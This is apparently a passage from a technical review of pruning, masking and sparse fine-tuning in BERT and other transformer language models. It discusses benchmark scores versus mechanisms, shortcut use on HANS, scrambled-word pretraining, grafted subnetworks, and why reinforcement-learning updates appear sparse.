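However, a trained output layer did the actual parsing in both kinds of model. The mask experiments show that pretrained BERT computes information a parser can use, not that it contains a parser. They also cover tasks close to what a language model must learn to predict missing words. Judging whether one sentence entails another may require a further step that pretraining does not teach, and none of these studies includes the same small-mask comparison for MNLI or RTE.

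## What benchmark scores can reveal about mechanisms

Most evidence about pruned and masked models consists of scores on GLUE or similar benchmarks. If a subnetwork scores about as well as the full model, researchers conclude that it can do the same task. But two models can reach the same score with different strategies, and a model can keep its score while losing abilities that the benchmark rarely tests.

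### One hundred models with nearly the same score

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the output layer's random initial values and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's validation set.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. In MNLI, when two sentences share many words, the first often entails the second, so a model can score well by checking for shared words. One HANS pair is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The words are the same, but the first does not entail the second. A model that relies on shared words gets this wrong, while a model that tracks who visited whom gets it right. HANS has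 only two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, extra noun in a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The last three rows cover only pairs where the correct answer is "no entailment". On pairs with shared words where the correct answer is "entailment", every model scored at least 93% overall, as a model that relies on shared words would.

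The spread on HANS is much too large to be sampling error. Each category has 1,000 examples, so an accuracy of 19% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, but the standard deviation across the 100 models was 17 points. The spread on MNLI could be mostly luck. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples and disagreed on about 680. If chance decided which model was right on those, the accuracies of 100 models would typically span about 0.9 points, close to the 1.2 that McCoy and colleagues observed.

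*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a similar result for MRPC. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated variation in the models' underlying accuracy was only 0.21 points. The best 15% of runs on the validation set did 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

The same pretrained weights can therefore lead to different strategies for MNLI that the MNLI score does not distinguish. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many minima that are equally attractive during training. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this view. In that work, the models among these 100 that handled shared words well lay in separate basins of the loss landscape from those that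 failed.

### Different abilities within one model

Subnetworks of a single fine-tuned model can also differ in this way. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, froze it, and trained masks over its heads and feed-forward blocks to reproduce the full model's outputs with a set number of those parts. In practice, the masks removed only heads. The researchers replaced each removed head's output with its average over the training data, and they repeated the search with 12 random seeds.

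With half of the parts removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their HANS scores varied widely. One scored 41.4% on pairs with swapped subjects and objects and 18.0% on pairs where the first sentence contains an "if" clause. Another scored 19.5% and 50.2% on the same two types of pair. Each had kept a different part of the full model's ability to resist shortcuts.

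With 70% of the parts removed, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the misleading HANS pairs. This result weakens Prasanna and colleagues' best evidence that all structured tickets win. Their three small MNLI subnetworks scored 75–77% after retraining, which a model can reach with shortcuts alone. These separate portions of BERT may all have learned the same shortcuts, which is much easier than learning entailment. Retraining could have given them other abilities too, but GLUE scores cannot show whether it did.

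Nine heads survived in every subnetwork. Four of them attended to words that appeared in both sentences, as did the heads that Kovaleva and colleagues had found in models for STS-B and RTE. Bhaskar and colleagues then removed heads from the intact fine-tuned model.

| Heads removed | MNLI | HANS, subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
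| One of the nine, in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three of the nine | 80.4% | 3.6% |

The full model does better on the swapped pairs than any of the 100 earlier models, probably because it trained longer. Accuracy on HANS keeps rising well after accuracy on MNLI levels off.

Removing the head in layer 4 lowers the score on the swapped pairs by 41 points but the MNLI score by only 0.4, so the head would look nearly redundant on MNLI alone. All the other weights stay the same, so differences between training runs cannot explain the drop. Heads that detect shared words seem to be necessary for avoiding the shortcut as well as for using it, presumably because other heads use their output.

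### Pretraining on scrambled sentences

Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to what a model learned in pretraining. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence so that no word kept its original position. The model could learn which words often occur together but saw almost no normal English sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned it on unshuffled task data.

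They compared it with three other models. One had normal pretraining and another had none. The third was trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes even the information about which words occur together. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for CoLA, which uses a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Words drawn by frequency | No pretraining |
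|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 91.0 | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.1 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| CoLA | 52.5 | 31.1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

On tasks other than CoLA, the model with shuffled pretraining scored only 3.3 points lower on average than the normal one. The CoLA scores are too unstable to interpret, because the normal model's score had a standard deviation of 21 and a second model with shuffled pretraining scored 50.1.

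PAWS, a dataset outside GLUE, tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Many of its pairs were made by swapping words, so word order often decides the answer. The shuffled model made nearly twice as many errors on PAWS as the normal model, but did far better than the models without useful pretraining.

When Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the PAWS training sentences, the model pretrained on shuffled text fell from 89.7% to 73.3% accuracy on normal sentences, and the normally pretrained model fell to 72.0%. The shuffled model apparently learned much of the word order it needed during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, which gives some support to the construction account.

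MNLI depends on word order much less than some other benchmarks do. A normally pretrained model reached 80.0% when the words in both the fine-tuning and test data were shuffled. Many pruned BERT models score about 80% on MNLI, so that score alone is little evidence that they use sentence structure.

### What the scrambled models had learned

These results count against the version of the reuse account in which BERT does well on GLUE because fine-tuning draws on grammatical mechanisms from pretraining. Sinha and colleagues argue instead that pretraining mostly provides statistics about which words occur together, and that these are a useful prior for fine-tuning. Their view is close to the starting-point account.

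However, results from the model pretrained on randomly drawn words suggest that a good starting point requires more than well-scaled weights. Although it trained for as long as the others, its share of the benefit of normal pretraining over no pretraining was only 31% on MNLI, 42% on QQP, and at most 16% on the other tasks, excluding CoLA. The shuffled model's share was between 72% and 98%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on learning how words relate to one another, and fine-tuning could reuse whatever mechanisms represent those relations.

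Tests of grammar separate the normal and shuffled models much more clearly than GLUE does. One test measured how often each model gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the incorrect form, in sentences where another noun came between the verb and its subject. The normal model did so 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors gave a less clear result. They recovered 80.4% of the links between words in parsed sentences from the normal model and 69.3% from the shuffled model. But they recovered 74.2% from the model whose pretraining text had no sentence structure, so the classifiers must have learned much of the parsing themselves.

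In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that shuffling had not removed all information about word order. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into word pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed in sequence and the model could learn that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

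To measure how much word-order information remained, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' output vectors to judge which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled model and 50% for a model with no information about position.

The shuffled model also fell further behind on harder tasks. On WinoGrande, where the task is to decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to, it scored 55.7%, compared with 62.9% for the normal model. Since guessing scores 50%, shuffling removed more than half of the normal model's advantage over guessing. On ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task, shuffling lowered the F1 score from 73.5 to 61.1. The small loss on GLUE is therefore partly due to the tasks GLUE contains.

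Average scores can hide a model's use of word order. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained classifiers to tell subjects from objects using BERT's vectors. In most sentences the words alone give the answer, as in "The chef chopped the onion", so the researchers swapped the nouns to create sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the classifiers identified the roles correctly in both versions, which shows that BERT had used word order. In the early layers, the results for nouns in unexpected roles mostly reflected each noun's usual role. Such nouns are rare, so the average score was high at every layer and hid this difference between layers.

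### Agreement with the original model

If pruning removes only idle parts, the pruned model should give nearly the same answers as the original, including the same wrong answers. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, measured this with two scores. Label loyalty is the percentage of examples on which the two models choose the same label. Probability loyalty compares their full probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$:

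$$L_p=1-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Identical distributions have a loyalty of 1, or 100%. Xu and colleagues used the method of Michel and colleagues to remove 45% of BERT's heads, slightly more than the 40% limit found earlier for MNLI.

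| Model | MNLI accuracy | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned | 80.9% | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| Pruned, retrained on MNLI labels | 83.2% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Pruned, retrained to copy the original | 84.2% | 93.3% | 93.0% |

Pruning lowered accuracy by 3.6 points but changed 12.2% of the predicted labels. Retraining on MNLI recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the retrained model disagreed with the original on 10.9% of the examples. McCoy and colleagues' separately fine-tuned models disagreed with each other on 6.9%, though the comparison is approximate because the two studies used different test examples. Retraining seems to have produced another model with a similar score instead of restoring the original one.

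On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.4% after pruning, and label loyalty was 89.5%, so the pruned and original models disagreed on 10.5% of the reviews. Because the task has only two labels, exactly one model was right in each disagreement. The pruned model therefore made new errors on about 6% of the reviews and corrected old errors on about 4.5%. The removed heads had influenced many decisions, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the average accuracy.

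### Accuracy on shifted data

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, tested pruned BERT models on data where shortcuts give wrong answers. They removed 28 of the 144 heads in three ways. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 84.0% and 84.2%, against 84.2% for the full model, but accuracy on HANS fell from 59.8% to between 53.7% and 55.5%. The pruned models lost about half of the full model's advantage over guessing on HANS, even though the removed heads looked redundant on MNLI.

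Magnitude pruning gave a similar result. At 60% sparsity, MNLI accuracy was 83.4% and HANS accuracy was 52.8%, but HANS accuracy had already fallen to 55.5% at 20% sparsity. Such light pruning barely changes the weight matrices, so lost mechanisms are unlikely to have caused that first drop. Differences between training runs may be responsible, because HANS scores vary greatly with the random seed and all the comparisons use the same full-model average over three runs. Bhaskar and colleagues avoided this problem by removing heads from a single trained model.

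The losses were also uneven within MNLI. Du and colleagues used an existing division of its examples into easy ones, which a model can solve with shortcuts, and hard ones. The accuracy gap between the two groups was 16.1 points at 40% sparsity and 22.7 points at 85%.

Pruning does not always make a model less robust. Xu and colleagues attacked their models by replacing words in the input until the prediction changed. Accuracy under attack was 8.1% for the original model, 9.1% for the pruned model, and 7.2% after retraining on MNLI. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) likewise reports subnetworks of BERT that train to accuracy comparable to the full model's and resist attacks better.

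How pruning affects a model's reliance on shortcuts depends on how researchers choose the mask. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng et al., 2022) trained masks over individual weights of a normally fine-tuned BERT. At up to 70% sparsity, the subnetworks kept at least 95% of the full model's performance on the original tasks and slightly outperformed it on HANS and PAWS.

They did better still with a loss that discourages shortcuts. A simple bias model first predicts the label from features such as word overlap. If its probabilities are $p_b$, the subnetwork's probabilities are $p_m$ and $y$ marks the correct label, the loss is

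$$\mathcal{L}=-y\cdot\log\mathrm{softmax}(\log p_m+\log p_b)$$

Suppose there are two labels and the subnetwork gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.11 if the bias model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives that label 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on examples where the shortcut fails.

When Liu and colleagues included HANS-type examples in mask training, subnetworks of the fine-tuned model reached nearly 100% on HANS at 20–70% sparsity. Subnetworks found by masking the pretrained weights also scored very high on HANS but did worse on MNLI. Liu and colleagues conclude that BERT contains sparse subnetworks that are almost free of this bias.

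That does not show that the unpruned model already had a separate mechanism for avoiding shortcuts, because training the masks on sentences like those in the test could have created one. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned whole heads partly because masks over individual weights can produce behaviour completely different from the original model's. The results do show that sparsity does not inevitably reduce robustness.

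### Memorised text

A head can also contribute to something that no accuracy test covers. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) pruned heads from GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models, which are text-generating transformers, without fine-tuning them for a task. They froze the weights and trained an on-off gate for each head, removing as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text, as measured by perplexity (lower is better).

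They then counted memorised passages. A passage counts as memorised if the model, given its first $k$ tokens, reproduces the next $k$ exactly. The table uses $k=32$.

| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity before and after | Memorised passages before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 to 9.16 | 5,540 to 473 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 to 7.32 | 20,000 to 2,875 |
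| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 to 6.73 | 20,000 to 3,500 |

Removing these heads lowered the models' perplexity on Wikipedia, so by that measure the heads were worse than redundant. But the models also lost most of their ability to recite training text. The heads therefore had a function, though a developer worried about privacy or copyright might want to remove it.

It is less clear that these heads specialise in memorisation. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the smaller Pythia model also cut the count, to 4,326, and raised perplexity to 18.3. The random control for GPT-2-XL is doubtful because the study gives identical counts for two different numbers of removed heads. Exact recitation is also fragile. If a model has a 6% chance of a wrong token at each step, it completes 32 tokens correctly only about 14% of the time, roughly the share of passages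 the smaller Pythia model kept.

There is some evidence of a selective effect. In that model, the average gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised passages, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that they did not compare memorised passages with equally predictable text that the model had not memorised. The improvement in perplexity may also be specific to Wikipedia, because they trained the gates on text from the same collection.

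### A better measure

A better test would compare the pruned model with the original example by example, on data where different strategies give different answers. It would measure how often the two make the same mistakes, and compare their agreement with the agreement between separately fine-tuned models. On MNLI, a pruned model that agrees with the original on less than about 93% of examples resembles it less than another fine-tuning run would. The test would also score each HANS category separately, since subnetworks with similar averages can have different abilities.

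The number of heads a model needs also depends on the data. Bhaskar and colleagues define effective size as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given dataset is within 3 points of the full model's. During fine-tuning, effective size stayed roughly constant for MNLI but rose steeply for HANS as the model learned to handle the misleading pairs. This measure would be stricter if it compared the subnetwork's and full model's predictions on individual examples instead of their accuracy.

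Two models that always give the same answers could still compute them differently, so researchers also need to compare their internal processing. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* does this by stitching, which feeds the output of one model's lower layers into the upper layers of another and measures how well the combined model performs.

The rise in effective size suggests that fine-tuning first relies on a small core of heads and then adds others that use the core's output. This partly fits the construction account, but the core may come from pretraining. Five of the eight heads that survived in every QQP subnetwork also belonged to the MNLI core. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may already detect repeated words before fine-tuning, but they did not examine them in θ0.

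## How few weights need to change, and whether it matters which

Pruning and masking measure how much of BERT a task needs. A separate question is how much of the model fine-tuning has to alter. With pretrained weights θ0, fine-tuned weights θ1 and a mask $m$, the two kinds of experiment run different models:

$$\text{sparse network: } m\odot\theta_1\qquad\qquad\text{sparse update: } \theta_0+m\odot(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

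A sparse network sets the weights outside the mask to zero, while a sparse update leaves them at their pretrained values, so the model stays as dense as before. The mask can therefore be much smaller in a sparse update. Chen and colleagues found that a random 30% of BERT's weights, with the rest set to zero, could not learn MNLI well. Several newer studies kept the rest at their pretrained values and got good results by changing 1% of a model's weights or far fewer.

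### Grafting fine-tuned weights onto the pretrained model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest part of a fine-tuning update that still does the task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks, mostly from GLUE, and then copied a few of the fine-tuned values back into the pretrained model, which they call grafting:

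$$\bar\theta(m)=m\odot\theta_1+(1-m)\odot\theta_0$$

The weights are not trained further after the graft. The search for the mask started with the 0.001% of weights that had changed most in fine-tuning. Every weight had a trainable score that could add it to this set or drop it, and 100 training steps adjusted the scores to reduce the task loss. The resulting regions contain at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500, compared with about 197,000 in a single attention head of BERT-base.

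With the larger of two training-set sizes, the grafted models kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned score on every task. Average scores fell from 92.0 to 91.3 on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 on sentence-pair tasks. Regions of the same size did much worse when they contained random weights or only the weights that had moved most.

The graft does not fully reproduce the fine-tuned model. On MNLI, the grafted and fine-tuned models gave the same label to 86.4% of the test examples, whereas McCoy and colleagues' separately fine-tuned BERT models agreed with each other on 93.1%. This comparison is rough because the models and training sets differ. Training the mask could also have added information about the task that was not in the fine-tuned model, since specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to graft takes about 125,000 bits.

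The result also depends on the optimizer. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent. When they fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, a more common choice that rescales each weight's step, they found no small region that worked. Rescaling lets weights with small gradients move nearly as far as weights with large ones, which probably spreads the change over more of the model. Penalizing the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning brought the small regions back.

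### Overlap between tasks

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together, then searched for a separate region for each task. The regions overlapped little, though those for similar tasks, such as MNLI and SNLI (another entailment dataset), overlapped somewhat more than other pairs. Two random regions, each containing 0.01% of the weights, would share only 0.01% of their members, so even a small overlap can be far above chance.

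Grafting one task's region mostly helped that task and a few related ones. The MRPC region helped on QQP, but the QQP region did not help on MRPC. Combining separately found regions for several tasks still kept around 70% of the accuracy gain on those tasks.

### A small switch or a small new part

On the reuse account, the pretrained model can already compare two sentences, and the few thousand grafted weights connect that ability to the answer. The small size of the grafted region supports this, because 8,500 weights are about 4% of one head and could hardly compare sentences by themselves. Nearly all the computation in the grafted model must use weights that still have their pretrained values.

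On the construction account, the region is a small new part that completes a computation the pretrained model could not perform, though it can still depend on the rest of the model. A grafted model's score is the same in either case.

Retraining the regions gives a reason for caution about both readings. Panigrahi and colleagues reset the weights in each region to θ0 and fine-tuned only those weights. They compared the results with BitFit, an existing method that trains only a network's bias terms, the constants it adds after multiplying by a weight matrix. The table shows accuracy for models trained on QNLI and tested on QNLI and two entailment tasks that were not used in training.

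| What changes | Share of weights | QNLI | MNLI, two labels | SNLI, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region, grafted | 0.01% | 84.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 |
| Region, retrained | 0.01% | 87.4 | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| Biases only | 0.1% | 87.8 | 60.5 | 57.4 |

The grafted and retrained models differ from θ0 in exactly the same weights, but one is 14 points better on SNLI. Knowing which weights changed is therefore not enough to know what the model learned. Training only the biases works well on QNLI, but grafting only the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model fails, so the weights that can learn a task are not necessarily the ones that ordinary fine-tuning uses for it.

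### Intrinsic dimension

A fine-tuning update can also be small in a different sense, by moving every weight but only along a few directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained a short list of $d$ numbers, $z$, and used a fixed random projection $P$ to turn it into a change in all $D$ weights of the model:

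$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz,\qquad z\in\mathbb{R}^d,\quad d\ll D$$

Training starts from the pretrained model, at $z=0$. The intrinsic dimension $d_{90}$ is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If each column of $P$ had a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the method would train $d$ individual weights, so a sparse update is a special case.

Searching along random directions can work if the good solutions form a large enough set. In three-dimensional space, a random line through a starting point will almost always cross a given plane but almost always miss a given line. Similarly, a search along $d$ random directions can succeed if good solutions have to satisfy at most about $d$ independent conditions. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore evidence that good solutions are plentiful near θ0.

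The table gives the estimates from a version of the method that also learns how strongly to change each layer.

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

Training just 207 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, to reach 90% of its full score on MRPC. But 90% is a low bar on this task, as it was for some of Prasanna and colleagues' pruned models. By their MRPC scores, a model that just reaches 90% has slightly less than half of the full model's advantage over always giving the same answer.

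The change in $d_{90}$ during pretraining is more informative than the values alone. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ for six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily, though pretraining included none of the tasks. The target at each point is based on the fully fine-tuned model, which presumably improves too, so an easier target is unlikely to explain the decline. Pretraining evidently leaves less for fine-tuning to specify. Both the reuse and starting-point accounts predict this. Under the reuse account, a model that already has the right machinery needs little further specification, while under the starting-point account, a good starting point has many solutions nearby.

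### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Current language models are also fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, in which a model typically generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from a program that checks the final answer. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after this stage. They included methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

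"Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models" reports that reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of the weights, although it was free to change all of them. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, changed 85–94%. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all layers and matrices.

Separate runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights. The table shows the share of each run's changed weights that the other run also changed. A pair of runs has two figures if they changed different numbers of weights.

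| What differed between the runs | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 61% | 37% |
| Training data | 27% and 67% | 15% and 37% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59% and 33% | 23% and 13% |

Mukherjee and colleagues then trained again from the start, updating only the weights that had changed in the full run. The restricted models scored slightly higher on average than the full ones, 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for an on-policy method called PRIME. Every weight also ended within 0.0001 of its value in the full model, but this is a loose test of similarity at the learning rate they used, 0.0000005. A typical step is about that size, so a weight would need some 200 steps in the same direction to move 0.0001, and many weights may never have moved that far in either run.

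The measured sparsity also depends on the definition of "unchanged". Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For one model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, 81% of the weights were unchanged under this rule, but only 52% were unchanged when the tolerance was a thousand times smaller. For another model, changing the tolerance made almost no difference.

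### Rounding and learning rates

Much of this sparsity comes from the number format. Most current models store their weights in bfloat16, which has only about three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If a weight sits exactly on one of these values and each training step moves it by 0.000003, the stored value does not change until the weight has moved about 0.00006, which takes about 20 steps in the same direction. These steps add up only if training keeps a more precise copy of the weights, because bfloat16 rounds each one away.

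Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by repeating their reinforcement learning runs in float32, a format with much finer spacing between numbers. The models performed the same, and the sparsity disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise found that only 0.54% of the float32 weights in a 30-billion-parameter model stayed the same after an update.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculated that a single step must exceed roughly $|w|/256$ to change the bfloat16 value of a weight $w$. *AuroraRL* (2026) measured Qwen3-8B and found that most weights were between 0.001 and 0.1 in size and most single steps were between 0.0000001 and 0.000001, far below that threshold. In the models that Miahi and Belilovsky trained, about 99% of the weights had non-zero gradients at each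 step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. The share of values that stayed the same depended mainly on the learning rate. Reinforcement learning usually runs at lower learning rates than supervised fine-tuning because it becomes unstable at high ones, which helps explain why its updates look sparser.

Mukherjee and colleagues had a different explanation, that the training data resemble what the model would already write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Both explanations can be true, because familiar data may push each weight less consistently in one direction, leaving more weights within rounding distance of where they started.

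Rounding does not obviously explain why separate runs change the same weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on different data. They measured overlap as the number of weights changed in both runs divided by the number changed in either. In the layer they report, this was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns of the weight matrices. Some of these updates were not very sparse, since two models with long training runs had changed more than 60% of their weights.

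Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained weights steers training towards changing certain weights, and that rounding only makes the pattern visible. To test this, they rotated the matrices of some layers, and in one layer also reordered the heads, without changing the model's function. In those layers, the overlap between the weights changed by training and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while it stayed high elsewhere. Part of this result follows from the design, because a head that moves to a new position no longer counts as overlapping even if training changes it in the same way. The test does show that training can change unrelated sets of weights in two models that compute the same function.

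Some of the overlap may still come from rounding. A small weight needs only a small change to reach the next bfloat16 value, and Zhu and colleagues found more small weights among the changed ones than expected by chance. Every run starts from the same θ0, so the same weights are small in each run. A better baseline would use random sets with the same mix of large and small weights, which would lower the excess overlap by an unknown amount.

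### Training a random subset

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, found that training can succeed using other weights, even if ordinary training keeps returning to the same ones. They chose random weights in the query and value matrices of OPT, a family of text-generating transformers, and trained only those. The table shows the average score over 11 language tasks with 1,000 training examples each.

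| Model | All weights | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 62.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 57.0 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 70.2 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 75.8 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 75.2 |

For the largest model, training about 130,000 randomly chosen weights was almost enough to match full fine-tuning. Earlier studies had treated training random subsets as a weak baseline, apparently because they used ordinary learning rates. The sparsest masks needed rates of up to 0.1, at which other fine-tuning methods diverged. The small training sets also helped. With the full training data for MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 81.2 when all weights were trainable, 80.1 with 0.1% of them and 72.2 with 0.001%.

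Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) extended the test to reinforcement learning in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They used three small Qwen2.5 models: one with 0.5 billion parameters, its instruction-tuned version, and one with 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, and sorting a growing list of names. They drew 20 random masks, each covering 1% of the weights, and trained a separate model with each. Nearly all of these models matched or beat full fine-tuning.

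The random masks all worked, even though they had almost nothing in common. The low overlap is expected, since two random 1% subsets share about 1% of their members. Performance held with as few as about 0.05% of the weights trained, dropped sharply at 0.01% and collapsed below that. Training also broke down more often with random masks than when all weights were trained.

The comparison with full fine-tuning is less secure. Runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps, and the full models trained at a learning rate of 0.000001. Miahi and Belilovsky trained similar models for 400 steps at three times that rate, so the full models here may have had room to improve. Matching their scores does not show that training 1% of the weights can match the best score possible with full fine-tuning. The tasks are also narrow, and Adewuyi and colleagues acknowledge that harder ones may need more trainable weights.

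Their other baselines show that the choice of weights matters somewhat. Training only the first layer or only the last did worse than training a random subset. Zhu and colleagues found that learning was slow and accuracy suffered when they trained only the half of the weights that contributed most to the main directions of each matrix. A random subset avoids these extremes because it includes some weights of every kind from every layer.

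### The winning-slice argument

In *SliceFine* (October 2025), Kowsher, Polat and colleagues define a slice as a block of neighbouring rows or columns in one weight matrix. They hypothesize that training any sufficiently wide slice of a pretrained network improves performance on a new task, and that training a few slices across the layers can match full fine-tuning.

The argument has two parts. First, slices of the same matrix are about equally strong, which Kowsher and colleagues check by comparing the eigenvalues of different slices in RoBERTa-base. Second, the pretrained model's internal vectors vary mostly along a few directions that are useful for the task, so a slice of reasonable width will affect some of them. If $k$ directions account for most of the variation, a slice at least $k$ rows or columns wide should suffice.

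The claim about single slices is weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that the loss have a non-zero gradient on the slice. A small enough gradient step will then lower the loss. Almost any slice of an untrained network also meets this condition. Equal strength across slices isn't specific to pretraining either, since blocks of a large random matrix also have similar eigenvalues. The theorem assumes that every slice overlaps with the useful directions, which is much of what needs to be proved.

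The claim about several slices is more substantive, and its support is mainly experimental. The method matched other efficient fine-tuning methods on language and vision tasks, usually by moving to a new slice every 500 steps. Heavily pruned models needed wider slices, which is good evidence that much of the fine-tuned model's performance depends on the frozen weights.

### Why runs overlap although random subsets work

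A simple model shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a task requires some output of the network to rise by 1, and each of $N$ weights raises it by as much as the weight itself moves. If all the weights can move, each needs to move only $1/N$. If training can use only a random fraction $p$ of them, each has to move

$$\frac{1}{pN}$$

If only 1% of the weights change, each must move 100 times as far for the output to reach its target. Adewuyi and colleagues needed a learning rate 100 times higher for 1% of the weights and 1,000 times higher for 0.1%, as this model predicts. The total distance from θ0, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, grows from $1/\sqrt{N}$ to $1/\sqrt{pN}$, or tenfold for a 1% subset. Xu and Zhang also found that sparser masks led to solutions further from the pretrained weights.

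In a real network, some weights affect the output more than others, and their gradients keep the same sign for longer. Unrestricted training changes those weights the most. θ0 largely determines which weights these are, so separate runs tend to change the same ones. The overlap therefore shows which weights training changes when it can change any of them, but training only the random subsets leads to similar scores.

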